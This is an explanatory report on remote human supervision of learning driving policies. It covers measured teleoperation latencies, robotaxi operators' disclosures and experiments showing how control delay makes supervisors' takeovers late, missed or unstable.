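# Simulating remote supervision of learning vehicles: control latency, simulation speedup and the reliability of human oversight

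## What does it mean to supervise a learning vehicle from a distance?

In remote supervision of a learning vehicle, a computer program drives while it is still in training, and a person elsewhere watches on a screen and takes the controls when the program makes a mistake. The program is a learned policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, throttle and braking. The person is the supervisor, and a stretch of driving in which the supervisor has control is an intervention. Interventions prevent crashes and supply examples from which the next version of the policy learns. If the supervisor reacts late or makes a mistake, the vehicle may crash and the next version may learn from bad examples.

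Lu, Zhong and Shi, in *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, trace teleoperation, the control of machines from a distance, back to the remotely controllable weapons of the 1870s. In research on learning from takeovers, however, the human has often sat in the car or beside the computer running the simulation. Moving that person to a distant desk adds a delay to a task that already depends on quick judgement.

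### One supervised drive

A car that is learning to drive in a town comes up behind a van parked half in its lane. Its driving policy runs in a short, fixed cycle that does not wait for a human. For example, the policy that Kieto (2026) trained in a driving simulator in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* takes in camera images, a laser scan, the car's own motion and a strip of the lane ahead, and outputs throttle, brake and steering values 20 times a second. Suppose the policy does not start to steer around the van when it should.

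A remote supervisor always sees the road with a delay, because each step between the car's camera and the supervisor's screen takes time. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) describe how equipment on the vehicle encodes the sensor data, which is too bulky to send raw, the network carries it, and software at the operator's workplace decodes it and prepares it for display. According to Lu and colleagues, high-resolution video needs at least 4 to 10 megabits per second, a rate that a cellular network has trouble holding for a moving car.

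The supervisor now has to judge whether the car will hit the van. For a moment, a policy that is about to swerve slightly late looks exactly like one that is not going to swerve at all. If the supervisor decides that the car will hit the van, taking over is simple. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs on campus roads in which the driver could press a button or just use the steering wheel or pedals. When the supervisor is remote, the command has to travel back through encoding, network and decoding before the wheels turn.

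Li and colleagues write the handover as a switch:

executed action = I × human action + (1 − I) × policy action

Here I is 1 while the human intervenes and 0 otherwise, so either the human or the policy controls the vehicle, never a blend. In a remote set-up, I changes only when the supervisor's command reaches the vehicle. Until then the policy keeps driving towards the van, even if they have already reacted.

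Finally, the system records the driving so that the policy can learn from it. Li and colleagues store the policy's own driving and the human's demonstrations separately, and update the policy from both during the drive. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses logs from production cars with drivers or safety testers on board. Each takeover produces a 60-second log, covering 30 seconds either side of the intervention, with the sensor data, the model's plans and what the human did next. The first half is especially important because it contains the mistake that prompted the takeover. Engineers train the policy on these logs and load the revised version into the cars.

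### Copying a driver, or chasing a reward

In imitation learning the policy learns to copy a human's actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a network on records of what a driver saw and did, adjusting it until its output comes close to the driver's action. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) names ALVINN, a small network that learned to follow a lane, as one of the earliest cases. Good drivers' demonstrations cover only the situations good drivers get into. One slightly wrong turn of the wheel puts the car in a situation no demonstration covers, where the next output is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Kieto gives the standard bound: if a policy errs at a rate ε per decision on the expert's own route, its extra error over T decisions can grow as fast as T²ε, since an early slip may spoil every decision after it. At 20 decisions a second, one minute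 of driving involves 1,200 decisions. Interventions address this weakness because the policy's own mistakes take the car into situations that the demonstrations missed, and the human then demonstrates how to recover. Researchers call this method human-gated imitation learning because the human chooses when to take over.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a number, the reward, instead of being given the correct action for each moment. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a high total reward over time, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones. The simulator that Li and colleagues used rewards forward progress and speed, adds 10 points for reaching the destination, and subtracts 5 for a collision or for leaving the road. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler reward for a real car,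 the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control. That reward depends on when the driver intervenes, so a driver who takes over two seconds late rewards the policy for two more seconds of bad driving. Because the policy learns by trial and error, it has to drive badly some of the time to learn how bad driving affects the reward, so someone has to supervise it.

### Driving, advising and supervising

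People who work on remote operation distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the vehicle directly, in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle controls its own driving, and the person supplies information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle. Shi and colleagues separate the two by how far the human's input reaches into the vehicle's software, which has sensing, planning and acting stages. Input that reaches only the sensing or planning stage is assistance, while input that reaches the acting stage, meaning the controllers or the brakes and steering themselves, is driving. The operator's equipment does not determine which job it is. For example, an operator might turn a steering wheel to indicate that a dark patch ahead is a shadow and not an obstacle, and if the software treats this as a hint about the scene, the operator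 is still only assisting. Robotaxi companies differ on which job they allow. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars, while remote staff at other services typically assist the driving software.

The safety researcher Phil Koopman thinks the industry relies far too heavily on the distinction between advising a car remotely and steering it. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues from such cases that what matters is whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, not whether the operator has a steering wheel. This is a persuasive argument about responsibility, but the distinction still matters for a study of delay. A car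 that is stopped and waiting for advice loses little if the advice comes half a second later, while a car that someone is steering travels several metres in that time. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, likewise judge that marking waypoints for the vehicle to follow copes better with network latency than steering it directly.

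Supervising a policy in training is a third job. During an intervention, the supervisor is driving remotely, because the command goes to the acting stage. Before that, the supervisor only watches and has to notice the error unprompted. A remote assistant usually gets a request from the vehicle, but a policy that is making a mistake may give no sign of it. Shi and colleagues include this role in their scheme as "proactive remote driving", in which the operator spots the need while monitoring. Koopman considers remote safety driving harder than remote driving, because a person who has had nothing to do for a long time grows complacent and reacts slowly.

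Remote supervision can work only if the supervisor understands the vehicle and can step in before harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, set this condition for real-time human oversight of any automated system. Fuel injection in an engine is their example of a system that fails it, because it is too fast for anyone to oversee. A person in the driver's seat can react quickly enough to oversee steering, but does not have much time to spare. A delayed picture and a sped-up simulation each reduce that time.

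### Delay, and two kinds of time

Latency is the delay that cameras, network, display and controls add. Round-trip latency is the total delay from an event at the vehicle to the arrival of the supervisor's command back at the vehicle. Neither includes the time the human takes to react. Jitter is the variation in latency from moment to moment. A link that varies between 100 and 300 milliseconds has a lot of jitter, though it may have the same average latency as a link that always takes 200 milliseconds and has no jitter. Real links have both latency and jitter. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, distinguish these from the delay that comes from the person, who may be distracted or waiting to see what happens, and they regard the human delay as less predictable.

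A simulator adds a further complication because time in it can pass faster or slower than it does for the person at the controls. Time for that person is called wall-clock time, and time for the vehicle is called simulated time. Each step of Kieto's simulator advances the simulated street by 0.05 seconds, however long the computer takes to calculate it. If the computer completes 20 steps in a second of wall-clock time, the two kinds of time pass at the same rate. If it completes 60, three seconds of simulated time pass in that second. The speedup factor, k, is the number of seconds of simulated time that pass in one second of wall-clock time. Developers like a high k because the policy gathers more driving per hour of wall-clock time.

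A supervisor's reaction time stays the same when the simulation speeds up. If a supervisor takes one second to react to a car doing 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres in that time at k = 1 and about 42 metres at k = 3. With a round-trip latency of 0.2 seconds, also in wall-clock time, the car at k = 3 responds 3.6 simulated seconds after the event, having travelled about 50 metres. The effective delay, D, is the total simulated time between an event and the vehicle's response to the supervisor, including reaction time.

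### Late, missed and wrong

A late intervention is a takeover that begins well after the policy's error began. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who waits while a robot vehicle veers off its path, and takes control only just before it would hit a tree. This prevents the crash, but the recorded demonstration shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment, not how to stay on the path.

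Their model of how this comes about is worth having. They assume that the supervisor keeps a private running score c of how bad each of the policy's actions is, adds it up over the last w steps, and intervenes at step t when the sum passes a threshold α:

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

With w = 30, a takeover at step 35 is a response to everything from step 5 onwards. An attentive supervisor has a low α and steps in early. Distraction raises α, and so does trust, because people start to expect the policy to correct its own small errors as it improves. A single serious error can still exceed the threshold immediately. The model covers only the delay caused by the human, and even a supervisor with a very low α will intervene late if the image they see is old.

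If α is high enough, the supervisor never takes over and lets an unsafe action pass, which is a missed intervention. For example, the policy might overtake a cyclist with half a metre to spare while the supervisor, having watched it drive well for an hour, does nothing. If the cyclist wobbles but rides on, the log looks the same as it would for a safe overtaking, and some learning methods will count the manoeuvre in the policy's favour. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues that rewards states in which nobody intervened.

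The third error is a wrong action, an unsafe command that the supervisor gives while in control. Electrek (2026) reports one from Tesla's robotaxi service in July 2025. The car would not move forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The operator was trying to free the car and was not training a policy, but if the drive had been used for imitation learning, the training data would have included the crash as an example to copy.

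Ren and colleagues point to another human failing, the unnecessary takeover, in which the driver steps in even though the policy's plan was reasonable. This can teach the policy to avoid manoeuvres that were fine. Unlike the other three failings, it need not endanger anyone at the time.

### Why the work happens in simulators

The Tesla crash was one of three that Electrek counts with a remote operator at the controls; in another, the vehicle hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. These crashes happened at low speed, but it would still be unethical to cause more of them to measure how often supervisors fail. Testing a policy early in its training would be riskier still, because it drives erratically and needs frequent rescue. Real roads also complicate experiments. Kendall and colleagues had to build an "undo" function into their system, partly because other drivers needed to use the road,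 and a human had to return the car to its lane after every failure.

In a simulator, an experimenter can restart after a crash and set the delay exactly. Holding each camera image back by four steps of 0.05 seconds always gives 0.2 seconds of simulated delay, and the experimenter can then run the same street and traffic again with eight steps. The simulator also holds the true position of every object, so a researcher can work out when the policy's error began and how late the takeover was, which often has to be guessed on a real road. *Q-OIL* (2026) used a simulated robot for similar reasons. Eight people supervised it during its training, and the simulation was meant to speed up data collection and provide a reference behaviour to compare with theirs. If eight people are still too few or too slow, an experimenter can use a scripted supervisor, a program that stands in for the human and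 makes errors at set times.

Li and colleagues list the differences in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise that can make a policy trained in a simulator perform worse on a real road. Simulation also changes the supervisor's situation, because a person watching a simulated car knows that nobody can get hurt and may well watch it less carefully for that reason.

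## How long are the delays in real remote operation?

The 0.2-second round-trip latency in the example above would be good for a real car. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.5 seconds for a test car in Luxembourg over commercial mobile networks. Other published figures range from under 20 milliseconds to nearly a second, largely because teams time different parts of the loop.

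Glass-to-glass latency is the delay from the camera lens to the operator's screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the delay from the operator's steering wheel to the car's. Together, these one-way delays make up the round-trip latency. Network engineers also quote a "round-trip time" for a message that goes to the car and back. This excludes delays in the camera, screen and steering, so it is much shorter than the round-trip latency that matters to a supervisor.

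### Where half a second goes

Provost and colleagues measured the delays with motion sensors on the operator's and the car's steering wheels, a small light in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's screen. When the operator turned the wheel, the car's wheel followed, its movement switched on the light, and the detector registered when the light appeared on the screen. Over 5G, the median delay was 311 ms from the operator's wheel to the car's, 190 ms from the camera to the screen and 498 ms for the whole loop. Over 4G, the whole loop took 516 ms. The 5G delay was close to the 4G one because this 5G network shared its core equipment with the 4G network.

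The team then split the average 5G round trip of 499 ms into stages:

| Stage | Delay (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 | subtraction |
| Preparing video on the car | 39 | frame interval plus timed processing |
| Network, car to operator | 15 | captured network traffic |
| Processing video at the operator's desk | 10.5 | timed |
| Screen | 8 | average wait at 60 refreshes a second |
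| Operator's steering wheel | 5 | captured USB traffic |
| Processing commands at both ends | 20 | two cycles of 10 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 | captured network traffic |
| Steering actuator and its controller | about 270 | subtraction |

The network accounts for about 25 ms of this, so the car's round-trip delay would exceed 470 ms even with no network delay.

The two largest figures, for the camera and the steering, are also the least certain. The team could not time either directly, so it subtracted all the other delays from the totals, and any delay it overlooked is included in one of these two figures. Video encoding may be one such delay, since the split doesn't list it separately. Still, a similar camera plugged straight into a computer took at least 100 ms, so 120 ms for the camera is plausible. Encoding can take longer for other sensors. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles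 over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) found that compressing data from a lidar, a laser scanner, took 47 ms and decompressing it took another 15 ms.

The steering figure depends on what counts as a response. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) reports median delays of 768 to 931 ms between the two steering wheels, timed when a magnet on each wheel passed a sensor. The newer method detects the wheel's first movement, and the team thinks this explains most of the drop to about 310 ms. However, a supervisor steering around a parked van needs the car's wheels to turn far enough to miss it, which takes longer than the first movement. On the other hand, the 2026 tests used a stationary car, whose tyres resist turning more than a moving car's. In the 2025 tests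 over 5G, the median was about 163 ms shorter at 10 km/h than at a standstill.

### What US operators disclosed

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their self-driving vehicles remotely. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the answers. All latencies below are one-way.

| Company | Typical latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) | Remote driving |
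|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not disclosed | not disclosed | no |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | no |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle, 80 to vehicle | none reported | no |
| Nuro | 200 | none reported | no |
| Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed | yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | none reported | no |
| Zoox | none reported | 333 | no |

Waymo's figures are medians. The company also published them in a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026), which compared the delay to the blink of an eye. During the median delay, a car doing 50 km/h travels 2 metres if the agent is in the United States and 3.5 metres if the agent is abroad. Half of all messages take longer than the median, and Waymo did not say how much longer.

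Doubling these numbers can give the wrong round-trip delay, because the delays in the two directions can differ. Motional's add up to 380 ms, whereas doubling the slower one would give 600 ms. Waymo's figure covers only the time that information takes to travel between the agent and the vehicle. The total is "a matter of seconds" once the agent has read the request and answered it. Other companies may measure different intervals, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them.

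Waymo and Senator Markey's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo points out that its US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, and argues that the network route matters more than the distance. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency. Both observations are correct, and the useful number for simulating an overseas supervisor is the extra 100 ms each way.

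Aurora gave no latency figure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explained that the company's remote staff only advise, and that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request. That reason applies less to Tesla, because its staff can drive the car. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort and says an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then exceed 10 mph. With the half-second round-trip delay measured in Luxembourg, a car at 10 mph would travel 2.2 metres before responding, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. The two remote-driving crashes described earlier, at 8 and 9 mph, would both have been within Tesla's limit.

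Waymo has a more restricted tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to drive onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo told the senator that it had never used the tool outside training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. May Mobility and Waymo called this confidential business information, and Waymo also withheld its incident logs and its ratio of agents to vehicles. Motional said the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but it did not say how many interactions there were. Without those counts, outsiders cannot work out how often a delayed answer could have mattered.

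When Markey's office wrote its report, no federal standard governed remote assistance, and each company set its own latency limit. For remote driving, the 5G Automotive Association, a trade body, calls for sensor data to arrive within 100 ms and commands within 20 ms, according to Fezeu and colleagues.

### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

Several companies argued that latency matters little for advice because the vehicle checks the advice before acting on it. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the remote worker was looking at an old image. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey attributes the same assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla's letter contains no such explicit promise. It instead lists limits on speed, acceleration and connection quality.

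The senator's staff countered this assurance with a case from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

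Markey's office raises the possibility that the agent saw outdated information. The NTSB does not mention latency and has yet to determine the cause. Latency seems an unlikely cause because the car and the bus were both standing still, and a typical delay from a US centre would have made the picture about 150 ms old.

The case is stronger evidence against the idea that the vehicle will catch a human mistake. Waymo gives the example of a car refusing a suggested path because its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin the software had asked a human to identify what its sensors were detecting, so it presumably had little basis for overruling the answer. The problem with school buses has also continued. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator opened a query into whether Waymo's earlier software fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over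 school bus safety violations* (2026). A supervisor of a learning vehicle has more power than Waymo's agent did, because under the switching rule described earlier the vehicle executes the human's command without checking it.

### Measurements on moving cars

The companies' figures show little about how latency varies during a drive. The best evidence on this comes from researchers who streamed video while driving around cities.

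Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) sent the same video packets over 5G and over a short-range radio network with receivers along the road in Modena, Italy (*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis of ITS-G5 and Cellular*). Packets typically took 2 to 3 ms over the roadside network and 18 to 20 ms over 5G. Roadside coverage was excellent along the equipped streets but stopped abruptly where buildings blocked the signal. 5G covered the whole route, but only about 90% of packets arrived at some junctions and between tall buildings.

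The team measured the camera-to-screen delay separately in a laboratory, at 150 to 160 ms, and added the network delay to get 162 to 178 ms. They call this total "end-to-end" latency and consider it suitable for remote driving, but it covers only the time video takes to reach the operator. It should therefore be compared with Luxembourg's 193 ms, not 499 ms. The total also exceeds the 100 to 150 ms that the same paper gives as the usual target.

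Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, tested a converted Kia Soul in Luxembourg and found an average camera-to-screen delay of 202 ms, with a range of 150 to over 300 ms. They read these times off a video of two clocks, a method accurate only to about 50 ms, so some of that range is measurement error. Sending a command and receiving its acknowledgement took 47 ms on average, with occasional spikes to 120 ms. The steering sometimes lagged up to 750 ms behind the command. The team judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.

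Their results also show that testing only the network can understate how much the delay in a remote-driving system varies. Jitter was 0.7 ms when they tested the network alone, but the standard deviation was 10 ms for command round trips and 32 ms for video, even if part of the video variation came from reading the clocks.

Fezeu and colleagues collected the most informative data on slow frames. Over several months they drove loops of 4 to 6 km in Minneapolis, streaming recorded camera and lidar data from the car over live 5G to a server in the same region. Uncompressed images from the front camera took a median of 73.5 ms to cross the network, but 16.2% took between 100 and 500 ms, and 8.7% took more than 500 ms. Commands sent back to the car took a median of 17 ms. These are one-way network delays, and in a real system the camera and the screen would add more.

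### Why the slowest few per cent matter

If 8.7% of frames are more than half a second late, an hour of driving contains over five minutes of badly delayed video. The median delay would be the same whether those minutes were scattered or consecutive, but a supervisor can do far more about a short stretch of delayed video than a long one.

In Minneapolis the slow frames came in clusters. When the connection weakened or the car switched from one mobile mast to another, new frames queued on board behind old ones. In one run with three cameras, the network delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. A car doing 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in 4 seconds. If the policy makes a mistake during such an episode, the supervisor will probably see the result too late to intervene, even if the median delay is low.

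These episodes may also coincide with driving errors. Fezeu and colleagues found that the car's connection often switched back and forth between masts while the car was turning, and the Modena team saw packet losses at junctions. A learning policy is likely to need help in the same places. If so, a safety estimate that treats long delays and driving errors as unrelated would be too optimistic.

Compression makes long delays much rarer. With a modern video format, only 0.487% of the Minneapolis frames took more than 100 ms to get from the car to the decoded picture, though compression reduced image quality somewhat. That still amounts to about 17 seconds per hour, and Fezeu and colleagues warn that an emergency could happen during those seconds. Software that adjusts video quality to the connection also helps, but in one test it took about 10 seconds to react to a sudden drop in capacity.

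A simulation of remote supervision can reasonably use a round-trip latency of 0.2 seconds as its lower limit. May Mobility's typical video delay would give a similar round trip if commands took as long to arrive as video. The Luxembourg measurements support 0.5 seconds as a central case and about 1 second for a car with slow steering. The simulation also needs occasional bursts of several seconds, which replaying recorded delays in their original order would preserve better than drawing a random delay for each frame.

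## Why does control latency make a human supervisor less reliable?

Latency delays the start of every takeover and then makes the car harder to steer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds and 6.9 metres during the half-second round trip from the Luxembourg tests. The supervisor loses that distance only once, at the start of the takeover, but steering stays harder for as long as they drive because every correction responds to a delayed image.

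### A late start

Most of the evidence on how quickly people take control comes from conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle and then alert the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a push of the brake pedal beyond 10%. An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the review calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road,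 whereas many participants in experiments were reading, phoning or watching a video. An attentive remote supervisor is probably closer to the manufacturers' average.

The review suggests why someone watching should react more slowly than someone driving, although these averages do not compare the two directly. The time people need to get their hands back on the controls hardly changes across scenarios, but the time they need to make a deliberate input varies a lot. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They presumably spent the extra time working out what the other cars were doing, which someone already driving would largely know.

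Drivers may make their first input before they are in control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* analyses 540 takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react to the request and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest needed 21.2 seconds for that second stage. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, explains that a driver's attention, grasp of the situation, decision to act and ability to steer safely return at different speeds.

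Even these times are too short for someone supervising a learning policy. They are measured from an alert, which the supervisor does not get, so they leave out the time needed to notice the error and, under the threshold model described earlier, to decide that it is serious enough to act on.

Control latency adds to the supervisor's reaction time. Suppose a car at 50 km/h fails to steer around a parked van, and the error becomes visible when the van is 30 metres ahead. The car will reach the van in 2.16 seconds. A supervisor in the driver's seat who reacts in 1.14 seconds has 14 metres left. A remote supervisor who reacts equally fast but has a round-trip latency of 0.5 seconds, less than a third of their total delay, has 7 metres left. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 12 metres, so the supervisor in the car can avoid the crash by braking, but the remote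 supervisor cannot.

Latency can also make occasional failures frequent. The 3.12-second average above had a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve and drivers had to press the button within 4 seconds, about 8% would miss the deadline. With an extra half-second of latency, 27% would miss it. Real takeover times include more very slow responses than a bell curve would, so the average is a poor guide to how often a supervisor will be too late.

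A supervisor can compensate for the latency by intervening sooner, on weaker evidence, but some of those interventions will be unnecessary because the policy was about to correct itself. Hurrying can also make the interventions worse. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time take over faster but perform worse, because they tend to overreact. Overreacting is a particular problem for a remote supervisor, whose car is already easy to oversteer.

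### Steering from an old picture

Suppose the car drifts to the left of its lane and the supervisor steers right. Because of the latency, the screen still shows the car on the left after it has returned to the centre, so the supervisor keeps steering right and the car crosses to the other side. The next correction comes late as well. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list steering too much, steering too little and uneven use of the pedals among the observed effects of latency.

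Engineers describe how far a correction lags behind the car's movement as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full swing from left to right and back:

phase lag in degrees = 360 × frequency × delay

If the car completes a swing every two seconds (0.5 Hz), a delay of 300 ms gives a lag of 54 degrees. A correction chosen when the car was furthest left then arrives when the car is already about 40% of the way back to the centre. With a delay of 500 ms, the lag is 90 degrees, and the correction arrives just as the car crosses the centre, pushing it out on the other side. Delay has less effect on slower corrections. At 0.25 Hz, a 300 ms delay gives a lag of only 27 degrees, so gentle steering can keep the car stable, although the car takes longer to return to the lane.

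The car itself adds more lag, because turning the wheel changes its heading first and its position in the lane only afterwards. Drivers offset this by responding to the heading as well as the position. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Learning Teleoperated Driving Behavior from Limited Trajectory Data*, express this for a straight road. Leaving out a limit on how far the wheels can turn, their rule is:

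steering angle at time t = −a × (sideways error at t − D) − b × (heading error at t − D)

Here a and b are how strongly the driver responds to each error, and D is the effective delay, reaction time included. If the driver responds too strongly for the delay, the car swings more and more widely instead of settling. The range of stable values for a and b shrinks as this quantity grows:

scaled delay = D × speed / wheelbase

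Doubling the speed has the same effect on stability as doubling the delay. *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads*, an earlier paper by the same group (Ji, Avedisov and colleagues), gives an example with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, of 2.73 metres. At about 10 km/h, the simulated car settled on its path. At about 20 km/h, with the same steering settings, it swung from side to side before settling on a straight path, and it never settled on a circle with a radius of 5 metres.

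For those settings on a straight road, the limit in the model is a scaled delay of about 1.09, which corresponds to a delay of 0.53 seconds at 20 km/h but only 0.21 seconds at 50 km/h. Human drivers are not bound by this limit, because they can steer more gently at higher speeds, and the model also ignores how tyres slip. But delay still limits how fast they can recover. In the model, even with the best values of a and b, the time needed to return to a straight path is proportional to D. Doubling the total delay from 0.5 to 1 second therefore doubles the shortest possible recovery time, and at the same speed the car travels twice as far before it recovers.

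The group also tested a human operator, who changed lanes in a simulator at about 14 km/h, with three runs at each of four added latencies. The operator began to lose control when the added latency reached 0.4 seconds. With no added latency, the operator's steering was close to the settings for the quickest recovery, but at long latencies it was near or beyond the stability limit. The researchers fitted their equation to these same runs, so the match shows that the equation can describe delayed human steering but doesn't test whether it can predict when another person will lose control.

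### How much of this happens without a human?

Delayed video is enough to make steering fail, even without human error. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the remote driver with a program that steered along the lane using the lane markings it detected in the video. They kept the program's settings fixed and ran it 180 times in the CARLA driving simulator, 30 times for each combination of delays, at a target speed of 30 km/h.

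| Added video delay (ms) | Added command delay (ms) | Routes completed | Sideways error in completed runs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |
| 75 | 0 | 93.3% | 2.73 |
| 150 | 0 | 50% | 3.91 |
| 225 | 0 | 36.7% | 9.25 |
| 150 | 75 | 30% | 4.64 |
| 225 | 100 | 10% | 13.15 |

The error column gives the distance the car stayed within 95% of the time. Video took about 62 ms to arrive even with no added delay, so an added delay of 150 ms meant a measured delay of about 211 ms.

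Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms of added delay, but the largest drop in their results comes earlier, between 75 and 150 ms. The worst runs also crashed and dropped out of the average sideways error, which is the only reason steering seems better with 150 ms of video delay plus 75 ms of command delay than with 225 ms of video delay alone.

Those two combinations each add 225 ms of delay in total, and the program completed similar numbers of routes with them, 9 and 11 out of 30. This fits the equation above, in which only the total matters. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites similar evidence for humans, a 2006 experiment with ground robots by Luck and colleagues in which it made no difference whether the delay affected the picture or the commands.

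The program was never distracted and did not need a second to decide, so its failures came from delay alone. They do not show where a human would fail, because a human takes longer to react but can also slow down, look further ahead and learn to expect the delay.

### When do human drivers get worse?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Speed and accuracy both showed their first statistically significant drop between 200 and 300 ms. Electrical activity in the brain changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, in a pattern usually associated with greater mental effort. The participants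 may therefore have been working harder even before the delay was long enough to make their driving measurably worse.

A test with ten people first detected a difference between neighbouring delays in the 200 to 300 ms range, but the harm may begin at a different delay. A larger experiment by Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found a higher threshold. *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* reports 700 simulated double lane changes by 20 people, with delays of up to 900 ms. Average path error was as low at 300 ms as with no delay. At 500 ms it was about 60% higher than with no delay, the first significant difference, and at 900 ms it was nearly four times as high. Participants also hit more cones at delays above 300 ms.

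In both experiments, people slowed down to protect themselves as latency rose, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues found no further significant drop in speed between 400 and 500 ms. Lim and colleagues' participants took longer over the manoeuvre as the delay rose to 300 ms, then sped up again beyond 400 ms while their errors grew. Lim and colleagues' explanation is that the drivers began to prioritise finishing over safety. A simulated supervisor who always drives more cautiously as latency rises would therefore be unrealistic.

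The threshold also depends on how difficult the driving is. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe a 2019 simulator study in which Neumeier and colleagues compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms in tasks such as parking, driving through a double curve and steering between pylons. A delay of 150 ms did not significantly harm driving. At 300 ms, driving became clearly worse in complex tasks, especially steering between pylons, but was often still tolerable in simple or slow ones.

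The strongest evidence that people can cope with latency comes from three Swedish simulator experiments reported in *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025). In these, 114 people drove through town and countryside with total latencies of 74 to 289 ms. Each course included hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. Performance differed little between latencies, although in two of the experiments participants felt significantly less in control at 289 ms. However, everyone drove the same course several times, and some participants learned where the hazards were and braked in advance, which could have hidden some of the harm from latency.

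Most participants did not realise what had changed. Of the 88 who were not told about the latency, only three mentioned a delay. Others blamed stiff brakes, oversensitive steering or their own tiredness. A supervisor who makes the same mistake may not know to intervene earlier or steer more gently. In the same project, 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely on a test track. Most noticed a change at the longest latency, 495 ms, and preliminary results show that they found the driving significantly more demanding.

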